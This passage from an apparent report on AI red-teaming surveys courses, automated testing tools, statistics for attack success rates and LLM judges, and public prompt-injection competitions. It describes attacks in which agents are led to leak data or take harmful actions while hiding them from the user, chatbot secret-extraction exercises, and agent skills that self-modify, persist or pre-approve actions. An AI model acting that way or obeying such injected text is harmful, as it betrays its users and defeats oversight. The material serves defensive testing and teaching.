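A company that adds one of SEC536's controls to its agent still has to test whether it works, and a few attempts by hand are rarely enough. A tester who tries an attack ten times will usually miss one that works 2% of the time. Automated testing makes hundreds of attempts practical. SpecterOps is a security company best known for BloodHound, a tool that maps how an intruder could move through a company's accounts. Its short course, Adversary Intelligence: LLM Tradecraft, includes AI-assisted testing.

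### Eight hours on building, attacking and using AI

*Introducing Adversary Intelligence* (Schroeder, 2026) announced the course on 30 September. *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes eight hours of material on three subjects. Participants learn to build agents and assess their design. They study attacks such as prompt injection, jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safety training) and flaws in the surrounding infrastructure. They also use AI for their own work, with labs on threat modelling, security testing and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

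Participants can use the course for 30 days. They also get a separate 30 days with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and access to the company's latest models. SpecterOps lists one run from 16 November to 15 December and another for all of December.

The course lasts eight hours, which leaves less than three for each subject, so it is an introduction and much shorter than OffSec's AI-300. It belongs to an on-demand academy that *Introducing the SpecterOps Tradecraft Academy* (Chiles, 2026) describes as a place for lessons that don't need a week-long class.

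OpenAI contributes to the course through Daybreak, its programme for security defenders. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026), Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's mainline models for common defensive tasks, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work. SpecterOps (2026) joined OpenAI's partner network in November to bring Daybreak Red to its customers, so it has a commercial reason to teach with OpenAI's products. Lagonsin describes the course's contents and aims but reports no measurement of what participants can do afterwards.

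### One test loop

Courses on AI red teaming commonly teach three open-source tools: NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT, and promptfoo. All three automate parts of the same loop. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a stranger's email can make the furniture shop's agent leak a customer's address.

1. Generate an attack. The tool selects or writes a hostile email.
2. Run the agent. Software puts the email in a test inbox, opens a new session and gives the agent an ordinary job, such as looking into a late order.
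3. Score the result. A check reads the record of tool calls and marks a success if the agent sent a customer's address to anyone else.
4. Revise. The tool rewrites the email in light of the score, restores the test system and tries again.

| Tool | How it generates attacks | How it scores them | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | "Probes" send large sets of known attacks | "Detectors" check each reply | A broad first scan |
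| PyRIT | People or models write them, and "converters" translate, encode or reword them | "Scorers" apply a rule or ask a model | Attacks that develop over several messages |
| promptfoo | A settings file describes the target and the risks to test | "Assertions" apply a rule or ask a model | Repeating the same tests whenever developers change the agent |

Garak mostly runs fixed attacks, while PyRIT can give an attempt's score to an attacking model, which then writes the next attempt. The difference matters because, as Nasr and colleagues showed, a defence that stops nearly every fixed attack can fail against one that adapts to it.

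Testers usually have to write some connecting code to use these tools on an agent. A basic scan sends text to a model and reads the reply, but the shop's attacker sends the attack by email, and the harm happens in a tool call. If testers check only the final reply, an agent that leaks the address and then writes a polite summary of the late order will pass.

### Deciding what counts as success

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that people often compare attack success rates that measure different things. They recommend specifying what counts as success, which attacker goals the test covers, and the conditions, including what the attacker knows and can do. For the shop, success might mean that the agent sends another customer's address to an outsider. The attacker might be a stranger who sends one email and can't see the agent's replies.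 A tester who writes this down before testing can't later count it as a success when the agent only quotes the email.

The number of attempts also belongs in the definition. Some researchers report the share of single attempts that succeed, while others count a scenario as broken if any of a hundred attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 is:

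1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

One report could therefore give the agent's attack success rate as 2% and another as 87%, and both would be right. Neither figure is much use unless the report also gives the number of attempts.

### What a run of failures proves

If an attack fails n times in a row, the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 50 straight failures, the tester can't reasonably rule out a true success rate as high as 5.8%, because an attack with that rate would fail 50 times in a row about one time in twenty.

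| Independent attempts | Chance of seeing a success if the true rate is 2% | Highest plausible rate after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 64% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 87% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 99.8% | 1.0% |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same calculation to defend ordinary tests against critics who call them worthless. A few hundred attempts are enough to learn something about a flaw that appears 1% of the time, but rarer flaws require more. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts without a failure.

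Results that include some successes need a range too. Suppose an attack on the shop's agent works in 10 of 50 attempts without a filter and in 4 of 50 with one. The measured success rate falls from 20% to 8%, but the 95% ranges overlap, at roughly 11% to 33% and 3% to 19%. A gap this large would appear about one time in twelve even if the filter did nothing, so the tester should run more attempts before recommending it.

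These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. A tool that writes many emails might have an average success rate of 2% because each email works 2% of the time, or because one email in fifty always works and the rest never do. Sending each email only once can't distinguish the two, because about 2% of the attempts succeed either way. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) therefore proposes running each attack many times, with no chat history, to measure that attack's success rate. With 500 runs, a tester could try 500 emails once or 25 emails twenty times each. It makes sense to try many different emails first and then rerun the ones that worked. The first success shouldn't count towards an email's rate, because the tester chose the email for that success.

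Each attempt also has to start from the same state. A note the agent saves during the third attempt may cause a success in the fourth. Before each attempt, the tester should open a new session, clear the agent's memory, restore the inbox and databases, and record the model's version. In a test of memory poisoning, the planted memory has to last until the later session, so the tester resets after the whole sequence.

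A failed attack is good evidence of safety only if it would have worked on a vulnerable agent. Kaur gives an example in which a method succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failure then cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 failed prompts from a fixed list to provide the same evidence if each prompt succeeded 0.1% of the time against an unsafe system and half as often against a safe one. If a method succeeds equally often against both kinds of system, its failure isn't evidence of safety. The shop can check its test by running the same emails against a copy of the agent with the filter turned off. If they fail there too, the test hasn't shown that the filter works.

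### When a language model marks the results

Ordinary code can check whether an address was sent outside the company, and most of FinBot's detectors work in a similar way. Code can't easily check whether a reply gave away the gist of a confidential policy, so testers often use a language model as a judge.

A judge's precision is the share of the results it marks as successes that really are successes, and its recall is the share of real successes that it finds. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the job had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.97. Three general chat models had similar or better precision, from 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

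A tester can therefore change the attack success rate by changing the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automatic judges on the same 1,040 replies. People counted 48 successes, or 4.6%, while the judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The cutoff also affected the rate. When a judge scored replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. The judges disagreed on only 112 replies, but those included 39 of the 48 successes that people found, so it is worth a person's time to run two or three different judges and read the replies they disagree on.

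False alarms distort results most when an attack counts as successful if any one of many attempts works. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of failures as successes has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 failed attempts. When *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected several attacks' success rates for the judge's precision, the attack that had ranked best in one comparison fell to last.

Judges also read text that an attacker may have influenced. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, adding harmless-sounding framing to a harmful reply changed the chat models' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges sometimes accepted answers containing only punctuation, and GPT-4o had false-positive rates of up to 35%. GPT-4o is old now, but testing a judge on a few empty answers takes minutes.

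*ATTCK-R* (2026) notes that a wrong verdict in an automated loop can also misdirect later attempts, because the attacking program plans its next message from the judge's last score. It also warns that errors tend to cluster, because a judge that misreads one conversation may misread similar ones. A tester can limit the harm by using one judge to guide the search and a different judge, or a person, to score the final results.

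To check a judge, two people should label a random sample of results without seeing its verdicts. The sample has to include attacks that the judge marked as failed, because some of them may have succeeded. *RedDarwin* (2026) ran this kind of check on 100 replies, and the two annotators agreed with the judge 95% and 96% of the time. Agreement alone can mislead when successes are rare. If only 5 of 100 attacks succeed, a judge that labels every attack "failed" will match the human labels 95% of the time but have a recall of zero.

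Once the tester knows the judge's error rates, a simple formula gives a better estimate of the true success rate:

true rate = (f − a) / (r − a)

Here f is the share of results that the judge marks as successes, a is the share of real failures that it wrongly marks as successes, and r is its recall. If the judge marks 6% of results as successes, with a = 3% and r = 80%, the true rate is about 3.9%, and nearly half of the marked successes are false. The correction is only as good as the human sample behind it, and the tester needs to repeat it after changing the judge or the kind of attack.

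### Automated and manual work on Crucible

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a free practice platform run by their company, Dreadnode. The 30 challenges mostly involved getting a language model to reveal a secret. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried with at least some automation, compared with 47.6% of those they tried manually.

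These figures are the share of user-and-challenge pairs that ended in a solution, however many attempts it took, which is not how testers usually define attack success rate. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. One automated session reached a protected database table on its 614th attempt, with a misspelling of the table's name. On a different challenge, a person got the secret in 12 attempts by turning the request into a word game.

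Users chose their own methods, so the study is not a controlled trial. People who can write an attack program may be more skilled or more determined than those who type a few messages and leave, which would make automation look more effective than it is. But users had little reason to automate an easy challenge, so automation faced harder problems on average, which would have the opposite effect. The data don't show which effect is larger.

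The way sessions were classified adds to the problem. Mulla and colleagues first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and language models for the rest. A user who gave up after three messages therefore counted as manual. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so the number of attempts alone could explain much of the gap. Making more attempts is an advantage of automation, but it doesn't mean that each automated attempt is any better.

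The automated group also includes people who combined automation with manual work. Of its 347 pairs, 160 involved only automation and had a solve rate of 76.9%, while 187 involved both methods and had a rate of 63.1%. Mulla and colleagues sensibly recommend combining human creativity with automated search, but their figures don't show that the combination works better. Some users may have tried a second method only because the first had failed.

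Researchers could compare the methods fairly by randomly assigning equally experienced testers to manual or automated work on the same challenges with the same time limit. They would also need to count the time spent writing the program.

### Students who bring agents

In *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied a student contest at CSAW, an international cybersecurity event. Every team used language models to attack ordinary security puzzles, such as weak encryption and flawed websites. In the main 2025 contest, teams had ten days to solve 16 challenges.

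| How the team worked | Teams | Average challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| People directed a chatbot and ran the tools themselves | 17 | 2.7 |
| An agent worked without human help | 2 | 5.5 |
| People and an agent shared the work | 3 | 7.7 |

These averages are weak evidence about the methods because one group had only two teams and another had three. Teams chose how to work, and those able to build an agent may have been stronger to begin with. Only 22 of the 75 registered teams submitted valid work. The study also had no group without AI, and the researchers counted solved challenges instead of testing what students had learned.

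The results suggest that people still helped with reverse engineering. The two teams with independent agents solved none of those challenges, while the three mixed teams produced four of a possible nine solutions (44%).

The contest's rules may be more useful to course designers than its scores. Teams had to submit their chat logs or the agent's complete record of actions, and they got no credit for a correct answer without supporting steps. OffSec's exam also allows AI, and records like these would help its markers separate the candidate's work from the model's.

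### AI testers that follow false leads

An AI agent that tests a system has to read web pages, logs and files that an attacker may have written. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) measured how false evidence affects such agents. They built 11 small websites with known flaws and hid a secret in each. In the altered versions, they kept the flaw and its solution the same but added a trap, such as a link to a fake administration page or a note that seemed to confirm a wrong answer.

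Golinelli and colleagues gave each trial a fresh container, a private network and a newly generated secret, so nothing could carry over between trials. Without traps, six models found the secret in 41% of 330 trials. The researchers then tested four of the models with traps and reported results for the five challenges that agents had solved most often.

The traps affected some models much more than others. GPT-OSS 120B lost roughly half to two-thirds of its successes to the two worst kinds, which offered a false goal or a tempting dead end. Gemma-4 31B kept nearly all of its successes. Agents that still found the secret typically took about 20 more steps, so a company that pays for each model call would pay more for the same finding.

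Some of the lost successes may be due to chance. Each model had only five clean trials per challenge with the default instructions, and a model with a true success rate of 55% can plausibly succeed in all five. After a perfect score, its results can only stay level or fall. The agents also weren't warned about false evidence, though a professional tester could easily warn them.

An AI tester that accepts a forged log entry saying a flaw has already been fixed may stop investigating and wrongly report that the system is safe. The agent in Park and colleagues' experiments similarly abandoned a correct attack after reading a poisoned write-up. A person should therefore check an AI tester's negative findings on the most important systems, as well as its positive ones.

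### What AI testers leave for people to do

AI attackers are already useful, but they vary a great deal from run to run. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) tested several models against one vulnerable system in 400 runs. The share of runs that fully exploited it ranged from 25% for a Qwen model to 85% for Gemini Flash-Lite. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 56%, but 98 of its 100 runs took different paths, which helps a tester who wants to find every way in. Claude's results look worse than they should because the test program didn't retry when the service was overloaded. Testers should record such errors separately from failed attacks.

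The best evidence on attacking agents for the stronger models of late 2026 comes from Kurakin and colleagues. Their groups of AI attackers eventually got past most of the models tested in nearly every scenario, so writing many variations of a known attack is becoming a less valuable human skill. People still did better than automated search in Nasr and colleagues' 2025 tests, but newer attacking models may have narrowed that gap.

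Human verification is still prominent in work on real software. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a November 2026 review in which two European Union cybersecurity bodies used models from OpenAI and other developers to examine 27 software projects. Software maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws and confirmed 95% of them as genuine. That rate is high, but it covers only the reports that maintainers assessed and doesn't show how many flaws the models missed. The flaws were also in ordinary software, so the figure may not apply to prompt injection, where one successful run doesn't show how often an attack works.

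Poland's national cyber response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in software from MikroTik, which makes network equipment. Its researchers directed the search, tested the findings on real devices and worked out what an attacker could do with each flaw. After MikroTik released fixes, the researchers checked that these stopped the attacks they had observed.

For agents, someone also has to decide which actions would hurt the company, write a definition of success that covers them, and check the judge. These tasks require information about the business that a testing tool lacks, such as the fact that the furniture shop can tolerate a wrong delivery estimate but not a leaked address. Some training now has people practise this kind of supervision. At Crossed Swords, a 2026 exercise run by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, participants in a new training stream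 built AI agents for cyber operations, evaluated them and worked alongside them as operators.

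## Public competitions: what large numbers of attackers reveal

An automated tool can send thousands of attacks, but many may be versions of the same idea. A public competition brings in people with their own ideas and gives them a reason to keep trying. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that the center supports such events because real attackers adapt to each target, so tests have to keep changing too.

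### The 2025 challenge

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a public contest on the Arena, Gray Swan's competition website. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 language models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed in every scenario.

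The organisers wrote 44 scenarios and released them in four weekly waves. Each one had an agent with simulated tools, a set of rules and a forbidden behaviour of one of four types:

- **Leaking confidential data.** A medical clerk's assistant shows one patient another patient's records.
- **Adopting a harmful goal.** A sales agent charges ten times the legal maximum for insulin.
- **Giving forbidden content.** An agent writes malicious code or a scam.
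- **Taking a forbidden action.** An agent reads a planted log entry and opens all the system's files to every user.

Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. An AI judge gave the first verdict, and experts at UK AISI reviewed appeals. Gray Swan (2025) paid 161 people a total of $171,800, with prizes for the number of successes, for being first to break a model in a given scenario, and for beginners' first successes. Five people tied at the top with 924 successes each and were ranked by speed. The tie suggests they had run out of targets.

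The attack success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Gray Swan divided successes by the number of individual chats, which gives a rate of about 3.4% overall, ranging from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. Zou, Lin and colleagues divided by the number of user sessions and got 12.7%. Their rate is probably higher because one session can contain several chats. Their comparison of direct and indirect attacks also uses sessions.

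| Forbidden behaviour | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopting a harmful goal | 7.0% | No figure |
| Giving forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often per session as direct ones. But Kameron Bettridge, a security engineer at a games company who was among the five tied for first place, told Croft in an interview for *Agent Red-Teaming* that indirect injections were "much harder". Each attempt could be harder and the success rate per session still higher if the indirect scenarios put off casual players and the skilled ones tried many times in each session. The direct and indirect scenarios also had different goals, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the route. To do that, the organisers would have to set the same goal for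 both routes and assign contestants at random.

### Attacks that also have to stay hidden

Gray Swan's next large contest on agents was the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. In most scenarios, an attack now succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and then wrote a reply that gave the user no sign of it. In one, an assistant that summarises email had to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Ordinary code usually checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

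*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 attempts by 464 people. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply met other conditions, including not revealing the harm. The rates therefore leave out cases where the agent disclosed what it had done, even though the damage, such as a payment to a thief, may remain. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the other conditions in about half of those cases. Opus 4.5's reply met them in about a quarter of such cases, so it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

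Many tasks can also be at risk even when only a small share of attacks succeed. Contestants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

The contest helped attackers by showing them the earlier conversation and the exact tool call they had to cause. The organisers also asked companies to turn off any filters around their models. But attackers got only one planted text per attempt and couldn't build up an attack over several exchanges. The success rates are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but they don't predict how often criminals will succeed against a finished product.

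### How far attacks carry over

After each contest, the researchers retried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that worked on a resistant model usually worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. In the later contest, 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against every other model. None of the attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5.

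A company that collects test attacks on a cheap model may therefore conclude too easily that its stronger model is safe. If it later switches to a cheaper model, it should rerun the tests, even if both models come from the same developer. In the July 2026 benchmark, attackers beat GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0% of cases, GPT-5.6 Terra in 30.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 43.9%, according to figures quoted by Schneier on Security.

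Some attacks also worked on agents doing unrelated jobs. In the 2025 challenge, one template succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, with the attacker changing only the harmful request. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a similar result from a competition with UC Berkeley, where the kind of fake approval that fooled an expenses agent could also inflate a factory's order.

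The number of successes is therefore a poor measure of how many weaknesses a contest has found. Dziemian and colleagues found that one person had submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment that shows how relying on the count can mislead developers. Researchers trained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. In the worst test, new attacks hijacked the copy with more training examples in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11. The test was small, but three of the four setups showed the same pattern. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in different words.

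Failed attempts can also duplicate one another. Willison (2026) warned that 6,000 failed attempts in a public challenge that June did not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. If the attempts had been independent, the highest plausible success rate would be 0.05%. But if most contestants tried the same few ideas, the challenge tested far fewer than 6,000 distinct attacks.

A single success isn't conclusive either. When Dziemian and colleagues retried successful attacks on the same model, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

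### Where the rates stand now

The models in both papers are old, but Gray Swan has kept running contests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October with $300,000 in prizes. Reflection also describes a three-week contest called IPI Black, in which people attack the complete agent software that companies ship. Such software is closer to what a professional assessor tests than a model with its filters turned off is.

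On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks that draws on lessons from the Arena. Its ranking for indirect injection is very different from that of the contest a year earlier, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the chance of at least one of 15 attacks succeeding was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the two best results. Claude models were close behind, while the figure for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%.

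Even the 2.3% applies only to an attacker who stops after 15 attacks. With many more tries, Kurakin and colleagues' AI attackers got past Gemini 4 Argon in about a third of scenarios.

### Games for people who are new to this

CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announced an online game for "anyone who can type", though its hardest levels were meant for experts. From 31 August to 29 September 2026, players posed as spies inside a criminal organisation and manipulated its AI agents using direct injection, indirect injection and tool poisoning. The game had three acts, and the top scorer in each won $10,000, $20,000 or $70,000. CrowdStrike said it would keep the game open afterwards for teaching.

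Players in CrowdStrike's game earned points for each puzzle, lost points for the tokens they used, and could replay puzzles to improve, according to IT之家's *CrowdStrike 推出国际 AI 安全挑战赛*. The token penalty rewards short attacks. One of Bettridge's successful attacks in the Gray Swan challenge ran to 4,225 words, most of them written by Claude, and would have lost many points under CrowdStrike's rules. A short attack shows that the player understands which part of the text matters. But a real attacker who can plant a long document has no reason to keep it short, so an assessor needs to test long attacks as well.

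Neither contest shows where beginners give up. The training site PentesterLab publishes how many students have finished each exercise, which gives a rough idea of where they do. Its *AI Security* lists 58 exercises, but 51 are marked "coming soon". In the seven that are open, students try to get a secret out of a chatbot.

| Exercise | What stands in the way | Students who finished |
|---|---|---|
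| Open Door | Nothing | 161 |
| System Prompt Extraction | A rule against telling the secret | 125 |
| Polite Refusal | An instruction to refuse requests | 101 |
| Encoding Request | Rules against several known tricks | 60 |
| Instruction Hierarchy | A stated order of priority among instructions | 60 |
| Input Blocklist | Code that rejects messages with certain words | 34 |
| Output Blocklist | Code that blocks replies containing the secret | 32 |

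Only a fifth as many students finished the last exercise as the first. The largest drops come at the fourth exercise, where the rules cover several familiar tricks, and at the sixth, where code starts to filter the messages. A course could add help at those two points. But the counts don't show how many people tried each exercise, and the later ones may have opened more recently. The counts also don't cover attacks on agents yet, because the exercises on document search, tools, memory and MCP are among the 51 still to open.

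### How the instructions shape the results

The wording of a contest's instructions may change what participants find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and found that the instructions varied widely. Some asked testers to find any bad behaviour, while others named one risk and defined it in detail.

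An experiment published in November 2026 used instructions from five real exercises for people, including one by Gray Swan and one by UK AISI. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same model wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them against five target models. Another model judged the 20,812 usable results.

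| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definition of the harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| How precisely they named the risk | 18.3% broadly, 16.1% more narrowly, 17.3% very precisely |

Naming the harm more precisely in the instructions helped some attacks and hindered others. Against GLM-5.2, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named the harm broadly and 5.3% when they named a specific one, perhaps because the model was trained to refuse well-known dangers. For psychological harm, the most precise instructions succeeded most often.

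The effects of examples and definitions are the least certain. Some of the five original exercises included them and others didn't, so another difference between the exercises could explain the gap. The measured features of the instructions explained only about 6% of the variation in results. The testers were also language models, which may react to wording differently from people, and they were trying to get harmful text out of a model rather than hijack an agent. The pattern did hold when the researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger attacking model.

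The practical advice holds up even if the exact figures are wrong. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results, because an exercise can't show that a system is free of harms nobody was told to look for. If the furniture shop asks testers only to steal customers' addresses, it learns nothing about false refunds from a clean report. It could give half the testers that narrow brief and ask the others to cause any loss they can.

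### What competing trains

Competitions give people a lot of practice at recovering from failure. Bettridge spent several hours rewording an indirect attack that had worked on every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it still failed on that model. Bettridge then started again with a much smaller goal, getting the agent to address the user by a made-up name. When this worked, Bettridge knew that the agent was treating the planted text as a message from its user, and completed the full attack in about ten minutes. Like the unusual word in the CV test, the made-up name was a harmless check on one step of the attack. Such a check can save a tester hours of rewording an attack that won't work.

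Contestants can practice this way because they see the agent's reply at once and can change one thing before trying again. A real attacker who sends a hostile email may never learn what the agent did with it.

The organisers do much of an assessor's other work in advance. They choose the agent, decide which actions would be harmful and define success, so contestants don't practise scoping (agreeing with the owner what to test and which losses matter). In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, contestants even received the exact tool call to aim for. Contestants score by submitting a successful attack. They don't have to explain its cause to the agent's owner, rate its severity, propose a fix or check that the fix works without breaking the agent's ordinary tasks, though FinBot does have one lab on defence.

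Contest winners are also unusual people. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the 50 most active of the 464 contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that Bettridge entered more than 1,000 challenges in nearly a year and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. Few security staff have the time or desire to do that. The winners' results show what determined attackers can achieve, which an agent's owner needs to know, but not what an ordinary tester could do after a course. Gray Swan has hired or contracted more than fourteen of the winners to work on attacks and new scenarios, so success in the Arena does matter to an employer that needs those skills.

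These results don't show that competing makes people better attackers. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so contestants as a group didn't become noticeably more efficient. That is only weak evidence against learning, because the contest added new scenarios and a new model partway through, and contestants joined and left. Gray Swan could test for learning properly by giving returning contestants a few unfamiliar scenarios at the start and end of a season, on unchanged models, and comparing each person's results with those of people who hadn't competed in between.

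## University of Washington Tacoma: teaching students to judge agent add-ons

*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes a classroom activity on deciding what to install in an AI agent. The University of Washington Tacoma ran it in spring 2026 in two cybersecurity courses, one for senior undergraduates and one for graduate students. The activity takes two class sessions of 60 to 90 minutes.

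The students judged agent skills, which are folders containing a text file, SKILL.md, with settings and instructions in ordinary language, and sometimes helper scripts. Wen and colleagues treat installing a skill as an authorisation decision, in which the user decides what the agent may do as well as whether the code is safe, for two reasons. First, the agent may interpret the instructions differently each time, so the user approves a range of possible actions. For example, a script might only list files that nobody has updated for a year, while the instructions tell the agent to delete any that look unused. Second, a skill stays in effect until the user removes it, unlike a prompt, which covers one request.

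### Harmless scripts, risky instructions

Students imagined browsing a marketplace that offered three skills, each useful to someone taking a course. The skills' helper scripts were all harmless, so a student who reviewed only the code would find nothing wrong.

| Skill | Useful job | Risky authority | Change that keeps it useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric reminder | Saves assignment requirements for later sessions | The agent adds text to SKILL.md, which it later follows as instructions | Save the reminders in a different file |
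| Approval shortcut | Reduces repeated confirmations during formatting and light cleanup | The agent treats related follow-up actions as already approved | List every action it may take without asking |
| Background reminder | Keeps to-do reminders active after a work session | The agent keeps running, with access to the user's notes | Make the reminders optional and give them an end date |

The first change lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. The agent will still read the reminders in later sessions, so hostile text in an assignment sheet could influence it, as in the memory attacks that AIGoat teaches. Saving only fixed fields, such as a due date, would be safer. The *Skills* documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, describes another control, in which the agent drafts a proposal to change a skill and a person reviews it before anything changes.

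Students also need to know how the user has configured the agent before they can judge the second skill. According to *Scan Before You Install* (2026), the agent's permission policy determines whether an action needs further approval. If the policy requires confirmation for every deletion, text in a skill can't override that requirement. If the user has set a command to "always allow", the agent can run it without confirmation. The worksheet covers only the skill's files, so an instructor could add a question about the agent's permissions.

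The activity may also teach students to misread two settings, though the skill's written instructions are risky regardless of what the settings do. It presents `always: true` as letting a skill act without consent and `persistence: true` as helping to keep the agent running. In OpenClaw, `always: true` loads a skill without checking requirements such as the operating system, and the documentation lists no `persistence` setting.

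Many useful skills in real marketplaces give agents risky powers. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and judged 5.4% of them malicious or suspicious. Another 1,306 seemed benign but had high or critical exposure, meaning an agent using them could do serious damage. The researchers found signs of autonomy in 1,501 skills, self-modification in 180 and a way of persisting in at least 46. Language models assigned these labels, so the smaller counts are rough.

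A skill's author can list the tools it uses, but this list is a poor guide to what the skill can do. The list removes confirmation prompts for those tools but doesn't block others. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable settings had a list, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do.

### A verdict before the scan

The worksheet has four steps, and students write a short answer for each:

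1. **Scope.** Identify the skill's files and its purpose.
2. **Evidence.** Read the instructions, settings and script to find what the skill authorises the agent to do.
3. **Risk.** Explain how that could harm the user.
4. **Recommendation.** Approve the skill, require changes to a specific instruction or setting, or reject it because no change would make it both safe and useful.

Students also explain what would change if the user sent the same instructions once, as a prompt, which draws their attention to how long the permission lasts.

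The evidence step works only if SKILL.md is clear. In an earlier study of 878 cybersecurity skills, *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (2026), Wen warned that people may run skills they shouldn't if the file doesn't explain what the skill is for and what it may produce.

Students must write down a recommendation before they run Agent Audit, a free scanner that checks code and settings for known risky patterns, so they can't adopt the scanner's answer as their first recommendation. After the scan, they revise or keep their recommendation and compare it with those of other students. Wen and colleagues saw some students use the scanner's finding to question their own reasoning, while others only reported it.

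In *Agent Audit*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) tested the scanner on 42 known flaws. It found 40 and raised six false alarms, while two general-purpose code scanners found 10 and 11. The researchers built the benchmark themselves. It covers agent code, exposed passwords and MCP settings, so the result may not apply to skills.

In the class, the scanner reported one finding for each skill, always the planted flaw, so students never saw it miss a risk or raise a false alarm. All three skills could also be made safe with a reasonable change, so a student could get every verdict right by always answering "require changes". An instructor could fix both problems by adding a safe skill, one that no reasonable change could make safe, and one whose risky wording the scanner doesn't detect. Four students asked in the surveys for harder or more varied examples.

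### What the students reported

All 22 students did the activity, and 11 answered surveys both before and after it. They rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

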